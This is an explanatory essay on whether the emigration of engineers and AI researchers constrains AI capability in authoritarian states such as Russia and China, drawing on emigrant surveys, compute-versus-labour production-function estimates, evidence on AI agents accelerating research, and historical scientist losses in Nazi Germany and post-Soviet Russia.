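# Emigration of technical talent as a constraint on authoritarian AI capability

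## How the loss of specialists could limit a state's AI

Brain drain is the emigration of highly educated people from the country that trained them. Much of the older debate about it concerned poor countries that lose doctors and engineers to rich ones. More recently, it has come up in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI) in authoritarian states, where voters cannot remove the rulers in free elections and independent courts do not bind them. These discussions are chiefly about Russia and China. When engineers and researchers leave such a state, it may find advanced AI harder to build. Programmers left Russia in large numbers after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and for decades many of China's strongest science students have gone to American universities and stayed.

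Such departures might reduce a country's AI capability, meaning whatever its own organisations can build and deploy. This includes both large general-purpose models and narrow military systems, such as software that picks out vehicles in drone footage. A state may be good at only one of these.

The idea that emigration holds back authoritarian AI is plausible, but it combines several claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

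| Claim | Evidence that would break it |
|---|---|
| Specialists want to leave | AI staff mostly prefer to stay, even while other people go |
| They are able to leave | Exit bans work, or foreign governments refuse visas |
| Those who leave are hard to replace | Laboratories lose senior staff and keep their pace with new graduates, returnees or people from neighbouring fields |
| They cannot do the work from abroad | Emigrants stay on the payroll and deliver the same work |
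| The missing work limits what the state can build | Projects stall for lack of chips, data or money while qualified staff sit idle |

All of these conditions have to hold at once, and most hold only to a degree. Suppose a thousand engineers leave a country. Employers fill 600 of the vacancies with people who do the job equally well, and 200 of the other emigrants keep doing their old jobs from abroad. The country has then lost the work of 200 people, a fifth of the number who left. If their projects were waiting for chips anyway, the loss to the country's AI may be close to nothing. But engineers are not interchangeable. If the 200 include the only people who knew how to run the largest project, losing them does great damage. Economists call this small group of exceptionally productive people the upper tail.

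### Why specialists leave, and where they go

Specialists leave democracies and dictatorships alike for better pay. Repression, war and conscription also push them to leave. Repression makes staying risky for anyone who has criticised the government or might do so. War brings sanctions that cut employers off from foreign customers and suppliers. Conscription gives young men, including many programmers, a reason to leave before they are called up.

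Specialists can act on these pressures more easily than their neighbours, though they may not feel them more strongly. In Meduza's *Less sadness, more frustration* (2025), a sociologist from OutRush, a research group that surveys Russian emigrants, said that people in IT and academia tend to adapt more easily abroad and are more likely to find formal jobs and cope with residence paperwork.

*The Democratic Drain* (Gest, 2026), which used Gallup polls from some 120 countries, found that dissatisfaction with governance was among the strongest predictors of wanting to emigrate. Among the IT workers in OutRush's 2024 survey, according to Meduza, 80% gave political disagreement with the Russian government as a reason for leaving and 37% gave the risk of being drafted. OutRush found its respondents partly through media outlets, social media advertisements and friends of earlier respondents, so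 they do not represent all emigrants. Because they had all left at some point, the survey also cannot show how many similar people preferred to stay.

Russians as a whole appear to have become less interested in emigrating after the invasion of Ukraine. *War Policies and Migration Aspirations in Russia* (Elinder, Erixson and Hammar, 2024) uses a Gallup poll that interviews about 2,000 Russians a year. The share who said they would like to move abroad permanently fell from 20% in 2021 to 12% in late 2022, as support for the leadership rose. The military call-up of September 2022 produced only a brief rise, among men of the age it targeted. Those who still wanted to leave were typically young, male and highly educated. But a national sample of 2,000 will include few programmers and perhaps no AI researchers, so the poll is weak evidence about either group.

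Specialists can emigrate only if their own government lets them leave and another lets them in. Western governments made visas harder for Russians to get after the invasion of Ukraine, and China has reportedly begun to restrict travel by leading AI staff at private firms, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. However, rulers do not always want to stop people from leaving. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Kamalov and Sergeeva, 2024) cites research suggesting that when activists leave freely, dissent at home weakens and the government tightens its grip. But an open border also lets programmers and scientists leave, which is a problem for the government.

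People who leave an authoritarian state often move to another one. Those in a hurry go where they need no visa. The Bell's *Russia's IT exodus and the Kremlin's futile efforts to reverse it* lists Armenia, Georgia, Turkey, Serbia and Kazakhstan as the main destinations of the first wave in 2022. Stanford CDDRL's *Migration, Integration, and Activism Among Russian Emigrants*, a summary of the OutRush surveys, describes many of the emigrants' new homes as autocracies. Elinder and colleagues found that China and Turkey gained in popularity among Russians who still hoped to move after the invasion. What the home state loses is therefore a separate quantity from what democracies gain, since an engineer who leaves a Moscow laboratory for one in Dubai deprives Russia of her work without bringing it to a democracy.

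### Which specialists are hard to replace

News reports of a technology exodus usually count IT workers, a category that includes web developers, network administrators and software testers. Russia's digital minister was referring to this broad group when he said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists were abroad (The Moscow Times, 2022). Most of them have never trained an AI model. Their absence can still slow the use of AI, since somebody has to build models into products, factories and weapons, but other programmers can often take over such work. In 2021 CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, found little evidence of a broad AI skills gap in the United States. The supply of software developers and data scientists was catching up with demand, and if there was a shortage, it probably affected only a few highly specialised roles, such as research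 scientist. The finding predates the boom that followed ChatGPT and may not apply to a country with weaker universities.

Published AI researchers are a much smaller group, and easier to count because they sign their papers. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) uses a sample of 675 authors with papers at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts roughly one submission in five. Of those who worked at American institutions, 27% had earned their first degree in China. Conference papers are a good record of who does research and where, but they miss engineers at companies that keep their methods secret, and they don't show whether an author could manage a training run on tens of thousands of chips.

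Few people can build a frontier model, which is a model at or near the best general performance in the world at a given time, and only a handful of laboratories offer the chance to learn how. Mealha (2026), in *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes*, estimated that perhaps a few hundred people can build such systems at scale. Fortune's *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (2025) cites estimates that about 2,000 people worldwide can advance research on AI and large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Both are rough press figures.

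Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, believes the pool of potential talent is far larger. In an interview described in *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet* (Ma, 2025), he said companies are betting that a "medium-sized handful of people" will find the remaining ideas, but he guessed that tens or even hundreds of thousands of people were capable of the work. Altman had a motive to play down the rarity of his own researchers, since Meta was trying to hire them away with enormous offers. Still, his guess and the press figures can both be right, because a few hundred people have the experience now and many more could acquire it. How much the loss of experts limits a state depends largely on how long newcomers take to gain that experience and whether anyone remains to teach them.

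The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* treats the number of AI workers as fixed only in the very short run, since universities train more of them, migrants come and go, and capable people switch from other fields. American universities awarded only 205 doctorates in "artificial intelligence" in 2022, but they awarded another 1,484 in computer science, and many of those graduates could do AI work. OpenAI has even hired researchers straight out of high school. An authoritarian government can add AI workers in the same ways, though it may find foreigners harder to attract.

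### Emigration, relocation, remote work and return

A specialist who moves abroad, even one nobody can replace, may keep working for the same employer, so the state's loss depends on the kind of move. A permanent emigrant settles and takes a job abroad, and the home country loses their work for good. Someone who relocates temporarily to avoid a danger, such as a call-up, may return. A remote worker lives abroad but stays on the home employer's payroll.

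Some specialists who study or work abroad later return home, sometimes with better skills than they had when they left. In *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, Johnston and Zegart studied the researchers behind the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Those who had at some time held an American affiliation were the most accomplished group, and most of them now work in China.

One person can pass through several of these situations in a couple of years. In the OutRush data that Kamalov and Sergeeva use, 16% of respondents returned to Russia between March and September 2022, and about 80% of those had emigrated again by the summer of 2023. A headcount on a single date would have recorded many of them as recovered.

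Remote work is the hardest of these to measure. The Russian minister who gave the figure of 100,000 also said that 80% of those who had left still worked for Russian companies, according to The Moscow Times, but he had reason to make the exodus look harmless. Kamalov and Sergeeva put the share of emigrants with Russian employers at around 15%. Their figure does not refute his, because it covers emigrants of every profession and comes from later surveys.

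Whether emigrants can keep working remotely also depends on the type of work. A programmer can maintain a retailer's website from Yerevan, but a military laboratory is unlikely to let anyone abroad log in to its systems. A government that distrusts emigrants may forbid remote work altogether, at the risk of driving them to foreign employers. The minister advised against strict limits for that reason.

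### Inputs and the binding constraint

If the specialists' work is lost to the country, whether this limits its AI depends on what else AI development needs. Compute is the processing power used to train, test and run models, and it comes mainly from specialised chips. Data are the text, images and other records from which a model learns. Methods are the algorithms and training techniques. CSET's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* lists data, algorithms and computing power, but not people, as the components of deep learning, the dominant approach to AI.

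A state's access to algorithms depends partly on its specialists. Many methods are public, and emigration doesn't take these away because anyone can read the paper or download the code. Others exist only in a company's private code and in the heads of its staff. Staff also have tacit knowledge, which people learn by working with others and find hard to write down. Specialists who emigrate can take private methods and tacit knowledge with them.

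A shortage of one input does not always matter. If a bakery has six bakers and one oven that is full all day, a seventh baker would add almost no bread. Output would barely fall if one of the six quit, because five bakers can still keep the oven full. The oven is the binding constraint, the input whose shortage limits output, so adding more of the other inputs helps little. If the owner buys a second oven, the loss of the baker will start to reduce how much bread the bakery can make.

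Economists use the same idea to set priorities. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, advised governments to look for the obstacle whose removal would do the most good, instead of working through a long list of reforms. Their model assigns each obstacle a value equal to the direct gain in welfare from loosening it slightly, which is zero if the constraint does not bind. For example, a country that taxes foreign borrowing heavily may gain almost nothing from scrapping the tax if its firms see little worth investing in.

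Emigration reverses this exercise because it reduces an input. The same logic applies to small changes, so losing a few engineers will hardly affect a country that is short of chips, unless they are among the most capable. A large enough loss makes people the bottleneck, even if something else was the bottleneck before.

For *Resource Democratization* (2024), Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues surveyed more than 500 AI researchers in the United States in 2022 to find out which input limited their work most. Specialised knowledge, talent or skills were rated very or extremely important to the success of their most significant project by 90% of respondents, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire people and about a fifth would first buy compute. The exception was researchers who already used a great deal of compute and said they needed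 more.

That exception matters here because anyone who trains a frontier model is a heavy user. Two-thirds of those who completed the survey were academics, and Americans could buy chips that export controls (government limits on sales abroad) keep from Russian and Chinese laboratories. Company accounts are more relevant. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, labour makes up between 29% and 49% of total costs at laboratories that train frontier models. That is a large share, but it does not show whether more people or more chips would raise output faster.

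### The dispute over talent as a democratic advantage

Writers who see talent as decisive are usually writing about the United States. In *Winning the Tech Talent Competition*, a 2021 report for the Washington think tank CSIS, Remco Zwetsloot called the ability to attract and keep foreign talent the "most powerful—and perhaps only—lasting and asymmetric American advantage". Sheehan and Zhuang consider American researchers and engineers one of the country's strongest long-term assets in AI. Alexander Yen, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argued that the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia became scientific hubs because talented people were free to come, work and leave.

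Two sources give different reasons to doubt how much emigration limits a state's AI. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, recalled becoming convinced between 2018 and 2020 that computing power was the central factor in international competition in AI. If he is right, emigration reduces a state's supply of talent, but talent was not its scarcest input. Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI Talent Base* instead questions the assumption that the United States has a natural lead in AI talent, citing the backgrounds of DeepSeek's researchers.

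The Quincy Institute's *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* argues that skilled people give a country an advantage only where its institutions can turn their skills into knowledge and products. By this reasoning, when a researcher leaves an institute that was wasting her abilities, her home country may lose less than the destination gains. The brief also warns that when the United States narrows access to its universities, China works harder to bring researchers home and to improve its own laboratories.

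## How researchers, compute and data combine in building AI

AI laboratories can usually make up for some of a shortage in one input by using more of another. A team short of chips can choose its experiments more carefully, and a team short of people can use compute to try hundreds of settings and keep whichever works. How much a state loses when its researchers leave depends on how far this substitution can go. Economists describe it with a production function, a formula that gives the expected output from any mix of inputs.

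### A formula for research output

A common choice is the constant-elasticity function:

R = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

R is research output, the useful findings a laboratory produces in a given period. K is research compute, the processing power used for experiments rather than for training the final model or serving customers. L is the number of researchers. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to people. The exponent r sets how easily compute and researchers can replace each other.

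The exponent r is hard to interpret, so economists convert it into the elasticity of substitution, s = 1/(1 − r). If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that wants the same output at the lowest cost will use about s% more compute per researcher.

If s is above 1, compute and people are substitutes, and a laboratory can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. If s is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits how much the other can add. When s is near zero, output depends almost entirely on the scarcer input, as in the bakery. When s is exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, K^a × L^(1−a), and losing a fifth of the researchers reduces output by the same percentage whether chips are plentiful or scarce.

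The formula does not include data. If data were added as a third input with its own weight, a shortage of data would change the value of researchers in much the same way as a shortage of chips.

### Two estimates from the same four firms

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure s for frontier AI research. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do research could speed up their own development, or whether a lack of chips for experiments would stop them. The value of s also matters for emigration, which reduces the supply of researchers, whereas such AI systems would add to it.

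They assembled 27 annual observations of OpenAI, Google's DeepMind, the American company Anthropic and China's DeepSeek, from between 2014 and 2024. For each firm and year they estimated staff numbers, pay, research compute and the rental price of chips. If firms choose the cheapest mix of people and chips, the formula implies

ln(K/L) = s × ln(w/p) + constant,

where w is a researcher's pay, p is the price of a unit of compute and ln is the natural logarithm. The slope of the line through the data is therefore an estimate of s. Whitfill and Wu gave each firm its own constant, to allow for lasting differences in productivity.

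The estimated slope was 2.58, which would make chips and researchers easy substitutes. A second version accounts for the fact that an idea that works in a tiny model may fail in a large one, so researchers have to test it near the scale of the models they mean to build. Its input is the number of near-frontier experiments a firm can run, which is the firm's research compute divided by the compute it uses for training. The estimate fell to −0.10, which the formula does not allow but which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, additional researchers would achieve nothing without additional experiments.

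The two results conflict because, relative to pay, calculations became much cheaper while experiments became more expensive. Firms bought so many more calculations that wages shrank as a share of research spending. Buyers who spend a growing share on an input that is getting cheaper are substituting towards it, so s comes out above 1 when compute is measured in calculations. But models grew so quickly that the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than pay. When compute is measured in experiments, firms spent a growing share on an input that was getting more expensive, as buyers do when they have no good replacement, so s comes out below 1.

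Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute for every firm and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments nearly constant, and that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so part of the equation's near-perfect fit is automatic.

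The first estimate is based on better data but is sensitive to method. It drops to 1.49 in a sample that starts in 2020, and to 0.89, below the dividing line, when compute prices are calculated differently. The second estimate stays at or below about 0.1 in all of Whitfill and Wu's checks. They also list limits that affect both estimates: the headcounts include operations and product staff, much of the pay data comes from job advertisements and salary websites, and the formula treats all researchers as identical.

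In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) assumed an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute instead of estimating it. They gave labour a weight of 0.8 and compute 0.2, because pay accounts for about 80% of value added in American research and development organisations. Compute doubled roughly every two years. At a weight of 0.2, that would double output every ten years, which is about how fast AI papers and patents grew over the long record, though scores on machine-learning tests grew much faster.

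If labour has a weight of about 80% in research output, losing a fifth of researchers cuts output by 16%. But a frontier laboratory spends a much larger share of its budget on chips than an ordinary research organisation does, so labour should have a lower weight. The Council of Economic Advisers puts labour at 29% to 49% of costs at such laboratories. With those shares as the weight, the loss is 6% to 10%.

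### The cost of losing a fifth of the researchers

The two estimates by Whitfill and Wu can serve as the ends of a range, with 0.1 replacing −0.10, which is impossible. Suppose a laboratory with equal weights (a = 0.5) starts with K = 1 and L = 1, so its output is also 1. A fifth of its researchers then emigrate, reducing L to 0.8. In a second case, the laboratory had already lost half its compute before they left. The table shows how much the emigration alone reduces output in each case.

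| Elasticity of substitution | Compute ample (K = 1) | Compute already halved (K = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| s = 2.58 (easy substitutes) | 10% | 12% |
| s = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 11% | 11% |
| s = 0.1 (strong complements) | 15% | 0.1% |

The figures in the bottom row use an exponent of r = −9. With ample compute, 0.8 to the power −9 is about 7.45, the average of 7.45 and 1 is 4.23, and 4.23 to the power −1/9 is 0.85, a loss of 15%. If compute is halved before the researchers emigrate, its term becomes 0.5 to the power −9, or 512, which is far larger than the researchers' term. The lack of chips alone cuts output to 0.540, and emigration lowers it only to 0.539, because the researchers who left had mostly been waiting for machines.

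The same emigration of researchers can be a serious loss or hardly noticeable, depending on which input was already scarce. A government might restrict chip sales to a rival and also try to attract its scientists. These policies reinforce each other slightly if s is high, meaning that researchers and compute substitute easily for each other, because researchers then matter more where chips are scarce. But if s is close to zero, restricting chips makes attracting scientists nearly pointless, at least until the rival finds more chips.

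A shortage of chips limits the damage from losing researchers only up to a point. In the bottom-right case, losing half the researchers would cut output by 7% and losing 60% would cut it by 21%, because researchers would by then be the scarcer input.

How much a state loses when researchers leave also depends on what it is trying to build. In the second version of the model, experiments count relative to the size of the AI system being built. A laboratory that aims for a smaller system can run more experiments near full scale with the same chips, so its researchers become valuable again. A Russian laboratory with few advanced chips might therefore lose little frontier research when a specialist leaves, because it was doing little, but still lose a good deal of work on narrow military systems.

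In the table, "output" means research effort, and Whitfill and Wu allow for diminishing returns to effort. Many people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so a 15% fall in research effort slows the improvement of algorithms by at most 15%. If the speed of improvement rose only with the square root of effort, it would slow by about 8%.

### What researchers said in 2022

Asking researchers is another way to find the scarce input. In a CSET survey reported by Gelles and colleagues, respondents rated talent as important far more often than compute. Unique data was rated important by 51%, about the same share as compute. The sample was drawn from a pool of about 31,000 people in the United States. Most had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and nearly 4,000 were industry staff added from LinkedIn. In total, 410 people completed the questionnaire and 123 answered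 part of it.

The survey's most useful questions for finding a binding constraint asked how often in the past two years a shortage of compute, data or researchers had made respondents reject, revise or abandon a project. Respondents had rejected and abandoned projects for lack of data or available researchers more often than for lack of compute, and 43% had never rejected one for lack of compute. However, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because of a compute shortage. This looks like substitution, with researchers who had too few chips mostly redesigning their experiments and continuing.

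Survey respondents expected compute to matter less in future. While 59% strongly agreed that it had driven the past decade's progress, only 40% strongly agreed that it would drive the next decade's. The share who strongly agreed that better algorithms drive progress rose from 31% for the past decade to 53% for the next.

These answers date from the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, and they describe a field of mostly small projects. The top bracket for a respondent's most compute-intensive project was "more than 500,000 GPU-hours" (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics chip). So few people chose it that Gelles and colleagues merged it with the bracket below. A cluster of 10,000 chips completes 500,000 GPU-hours in about two days.

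Even then, they noted that compute was holding back progress on large general-purpose models, a problem that affected only a small minority of researchers. Compute has since become a greater constraint on frontier training, because larger models make realistic experiments more expensive and laboratories now also need chips to run AI systems that do research work. The survey is therefore a better guide to an authoritarian state's university research and narrow applications than to its frontier models.

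### Why head counts mislead

Whitfill and Wu, like Douglas and Verstyuk, count every researcher equally in the production function, although Douglas and Verstyuk acknowledge that people differ greatly in productivity. This simplification may do little harm in a study of total output over decades, but it can hide most of the loss from emigration, because the people who leave are not a random sample.

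If ten of a laboratory's 100 researchers are each nine times as productive as each of the other ninety, those ten do half the work. The laboratory loses 11% of its effective labour if twenty of the less productive researchers leave, but 56% if the twenty who leave include all ten of the most productive. With ample compute and s = 2.58, output falls by 6% in the first case and 30% in the second, although newspapers would report in both cases that a fifth of the staff had left.

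A shortage of chips does less to limit the loss of output when the researchers who leave include the stars. With compute halved and s = 0.1, losing a fifth of identical researchers reduced output by 0.1%, but losing the ten stars and ten others reduces it by 14%.

Weighting people by productivity may still be inadequate, because it implies that enough weak researchers can match a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, rejects this using the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Under the usual formula, some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible. If only a few people can do some tasks, those people are a separate input, and new graduates cannot replace them until they have acquired the same skills.

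The best researchers may also matter more where chips are short. Whitfill and Wu point out that labour replaces compute mainly through better choice and design of experiments. A laboratory that can run only ten large experiments a year depends heavily on whoever chooses them. The average elasticity for a whole staff is a poor guide to that person's importance, and nobody has estimated an elasticity for the best researchers alone.

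### AI systems in place of missing researchers

All these estimates use data from before AI systems did much research themselves. By late 2026, AI systems were doing a good deal of research at American laboratories, so a state might be able to use such systems to replace researchers who emigrate.

The most direct evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Other ways of analysing the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration,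 and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

If the pace of AI progress really doubled, AI must have multiplied researchers' labour by much more than two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Better models come partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms, so doubling overall progress through software alone takes two to three times as much algorithmic progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If these two inputs have equal weights in a Cobb-Douglas function and compute is fixed, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up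 in algorithmic progress, a factor of four to nine.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, raises this figure to perhaps ten because researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about twelve.

METR's finding is also relevant to the dispute about s. In the earlier laboratory example, with compute fixed, doubling research output takes 3.2 times as much labour at s = 2.58 and four times as much at s = 1. At s = 0.1, even unlimited labour would raise output by only 8%. A doubling driven mainly by AI labour is therefore hard to reconcile with a value near zero, unless Anthropic previously had far more compute than its staff could use. The bottom row of the table thus looks too extreme, at least for a well-equipped laboratory.

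A laboratory that loses a fifth of its staff can recover its old pace if those who remain become 25% more productive, a small gain next to a factor of ten. That comparison assumes that AI can do the work the emigrants did. Even if the laboratory recovers its old pace, it may still fall behind, because its competitors can use AI as well.

AI does some kinds of research work far better than others. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. But METR also found that models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. When it asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its researchers considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue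 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

OpenAI's internal figures are just as uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such internal data with extrapolations from test results. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed internally. That gap is a reason to discount forecasts of fully automated laboratories, but it does not contradict the speed-up METR measured.

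OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described the company's system as a research intern that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. So for now, AI can substitute for many of the programmers and junior researchers a state loses, but much less for the few who decide what to try next.

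Tadepalli's model can be used to estimate how AI agents change the value of the researchers who stay. It divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only humans can do, and assumes that neither kind easily replaces the other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. Suppose AI can do half the tasks and each researcher has agents equal to ten more researchers. Output is then about 4.3 times what it would be without AI. If a fifth of the humans leave, output falls by 17%, almost as much as the 20% a laboratory without AI would lose, because the tasks that only people can do still limit what the laboratory can produce.

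The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it cannot be used to determine whether chips would become the limit first. Output in the model depends heavily on the supply of agents. It only doubles if the agents are equal to one additional researcher per person instead of ten.

AI agents run on chips, and American laboratories use agents on a scale few others could afford. OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Udinmwen reports that some researchers spent as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents, which would come to nearly $6 million over a working year.

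The agents' work also creates demand for more experiments. The Rundown AI noted that experiments per active OpenAI researcher reached a record in August 2026, but available compute had also grown so much that nobody could tell how much of the rise was due to agents. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

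A state that wants to replace emigrants with AI therefore needs chips both to run the agents and to test their ideas. If export controls have already left it short of chips, as they have Russia and to a lesser degree China, the shortage limits how much work the agents can do as well as how many experiments it can run. It would also have to use different models, because the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported came from internal systems, some of them unreleased.

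## What earlier losses of scientists did to the countries they left

Modern AI is too young for anyone to have followed a laboratory for decades after its staff emigrated, so evidence of lasting damage comes from older sciences. The best of it comes from Nazi Germany, because the losses there were sudden and unrelated to how well a department was doing. In other cases, scientists often leave places that are already in decline, which makes it hard to tell whether their departure caused the decline.

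### Scholars and buildings in Germany and Austria

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law that expelled Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included most German professors. Universities lost about 15% of their researchers within two years. Germany annexed Austria in 1938 and extended the dismissals to universities there. Allied bombing later destroyed many university buildings in both countries.

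Because these two disasters hit some departments harder than others, the economist Fabian Waldinger could compare how losing scientists and losing facilities affected scientific output (*Bombs, brains, and science*, 2016). The mathematics department at Göttingen lost more than half its staff, while departments that employed no Jewish or politically suspect scholars lost nobody. Only some departments lost their buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run (a standard deviation measures how widely output normally varies). Losing 10% of its physical capital reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, a quarter as much.

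The loss of scientists also did longer-lasting harm than the bombing. Ganguli and Waldinger (2023), reviewing this research in *War and Science in Ukraine*, report that bomb damage still lowered output by about 5% in 1950, but most of the effect had gone by 1961. By 1970 the bombed departments were doing slightly better than the others, probably because rebuilding had given them newer facilities. Universities that had lost more Jewish scientists did not recover for at least half a century.

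These are differences between departments, so they do not directly measure the national loss. They overstate what Germany lost if good students and money moved from damaged departments to intact ones, and understate it if the dismissals hurt science everywhere. The dismissals also do not fully explain the shift of scientific leadership from Germany to the United States. Waldinger cites quantitative work that attributes only a mild role to them.

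Early figures from Ukraine are consistent with the German pattern. Ganguli and Waldinger found that Ukrainian scientists published about 10% fewer papers in 2022 than in 2021, and that the decline was no steeper at universities with war damage than at others. They attribute most of the decline to the loss of people and of foreign collaboration. But papers take months or years to appear, so the effect of ruined laboratories may not have shown up yet.

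### Colleagues, co-authors and students

A department that loses scientists loses their future work, and the colleagues who remain may also work less well without them. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009) tests for this second loss by following the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938. The Nazi dismissals removed between 13% and 18% of the scientists in each field, and those dismissed included Albert Einstein and John von Neumann.

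Waldinger found no sign that scientists published less after colleagues in their own department were dismissed, even when he counted only colleagues in the same specialism. The published version, *Peer effects in science* (2012), adds that even very good scientists did not affect the productivity of those around them.

Losing a co-author of average quality, by contrast, reduced a scientist's productivity by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry in the 2009 version, and losing a better one reduced it more. Productivity fell only among scientists who had published with the dismissed colleague in the previous four years. Waldinger compares this with a study by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang of present-day life scientists, whose output fell by 5% to 10% when a prolific co-author died.

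The professors who stayed worked as well as before, but their departments did badly for decades, probably because universities could not find equally good replacements for those who were dismissed. Many of the dismissed had been among the best in their fields, and universities could not fill most of the vacant posts straight away.

The loss of professors also harmed their departments' students. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) covers students who took doctorates in mathematics at German universities between 1923 and 1938, and compares those whose departments lost professors with those whose departments did not. It measures a department's quality by how often other mathematicians cited its staff. When quality fell by one standard deviation, a student became 13 percentage points less likely to publish the dissertation in a top journal and 10 points less likely to become a full professor.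 The student's work also received about six fewer lifetime citations, against an average of eleven.

Established mathematicians could evidently manage without their departed colleagues, but students did worse without good teachers. Part of the damage from losing senior people therefore appears only years later, when their students would have been doing their best work, so a survey of laboratory output soon after an exodus would miss it.

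### What American chemistry gained

By 1944, about 133,000 German Jewish émigrés had found refuge in the United States, including about 2,400 academics, according to a review of *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014). The paper examines whether their arrival made Americans more inventive. It focuses on chemistry because chemists patent their discoveries, whereas much physics research was secret and so was never patented.

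Moser and colleagues compared American patenting in the émigrés' research fields with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting rose by 31% in the émigré fields and stayed high into the 1950s, according to NBER's summary, *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014). Because émigrés might have moved into fields that were already growing, the three economists also looked at the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when they had no reason to plan for an American career. They again found a substantial rise.

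Most of the gain came from Americans who were new to these fields. Those already working in them did not become more productive. The 31% is a poor measure of Germany's loss because it includes inventions by people who had never worked in Germany and might have spent their careers on something else. Germany lost the émigrés' work and whatever their German students and co-authors would have achieved with them.

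### Soviet science after 1991

The collapse of the Soviet Union opened the borders and took away most research funding. In 1988 the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had roughly a quarter of the world's scientists and engineers. A few years later many Soviet scientists were earning a few dollars a month, or nothing. Dezhina and Graham (2002) studied the decade that followed, in which many leading scientists took posts abroad and thousands of others left science. Between 1991 and 1993, the number of researchers in Russian industry and higher education fell by about a third. Much of what might look like brain drain was therefore people changing careers at home.

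Publication records give some idea of who emigrated from Russia, though not in the first years after the Soviet collapse. In *Brain Drain and Brain Gain in Russia*, Subbotin and Aref (2021) tracked researchers' moves through the affiliations listed on 2.4 million publications from 1996 to 2020. They found that 5.2% of the researchers had moved between countries, but that this group had contributed to 28% of the publications. Russia lost more researchers than it gained in the late 1990s and early 2000s, after which arrivals and departures roughly balanced. Over the whole period, those who left outnumbered and outperformed those who arrived, and mathematics was among the fields with the largest net loss. Subbotin and Aref also cite studies of single fields with differing results. One found that most moves by mathematicians between 2008 and 2018 were temporary, and another found that the large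 majority of computer scientists who emigrated never came back.

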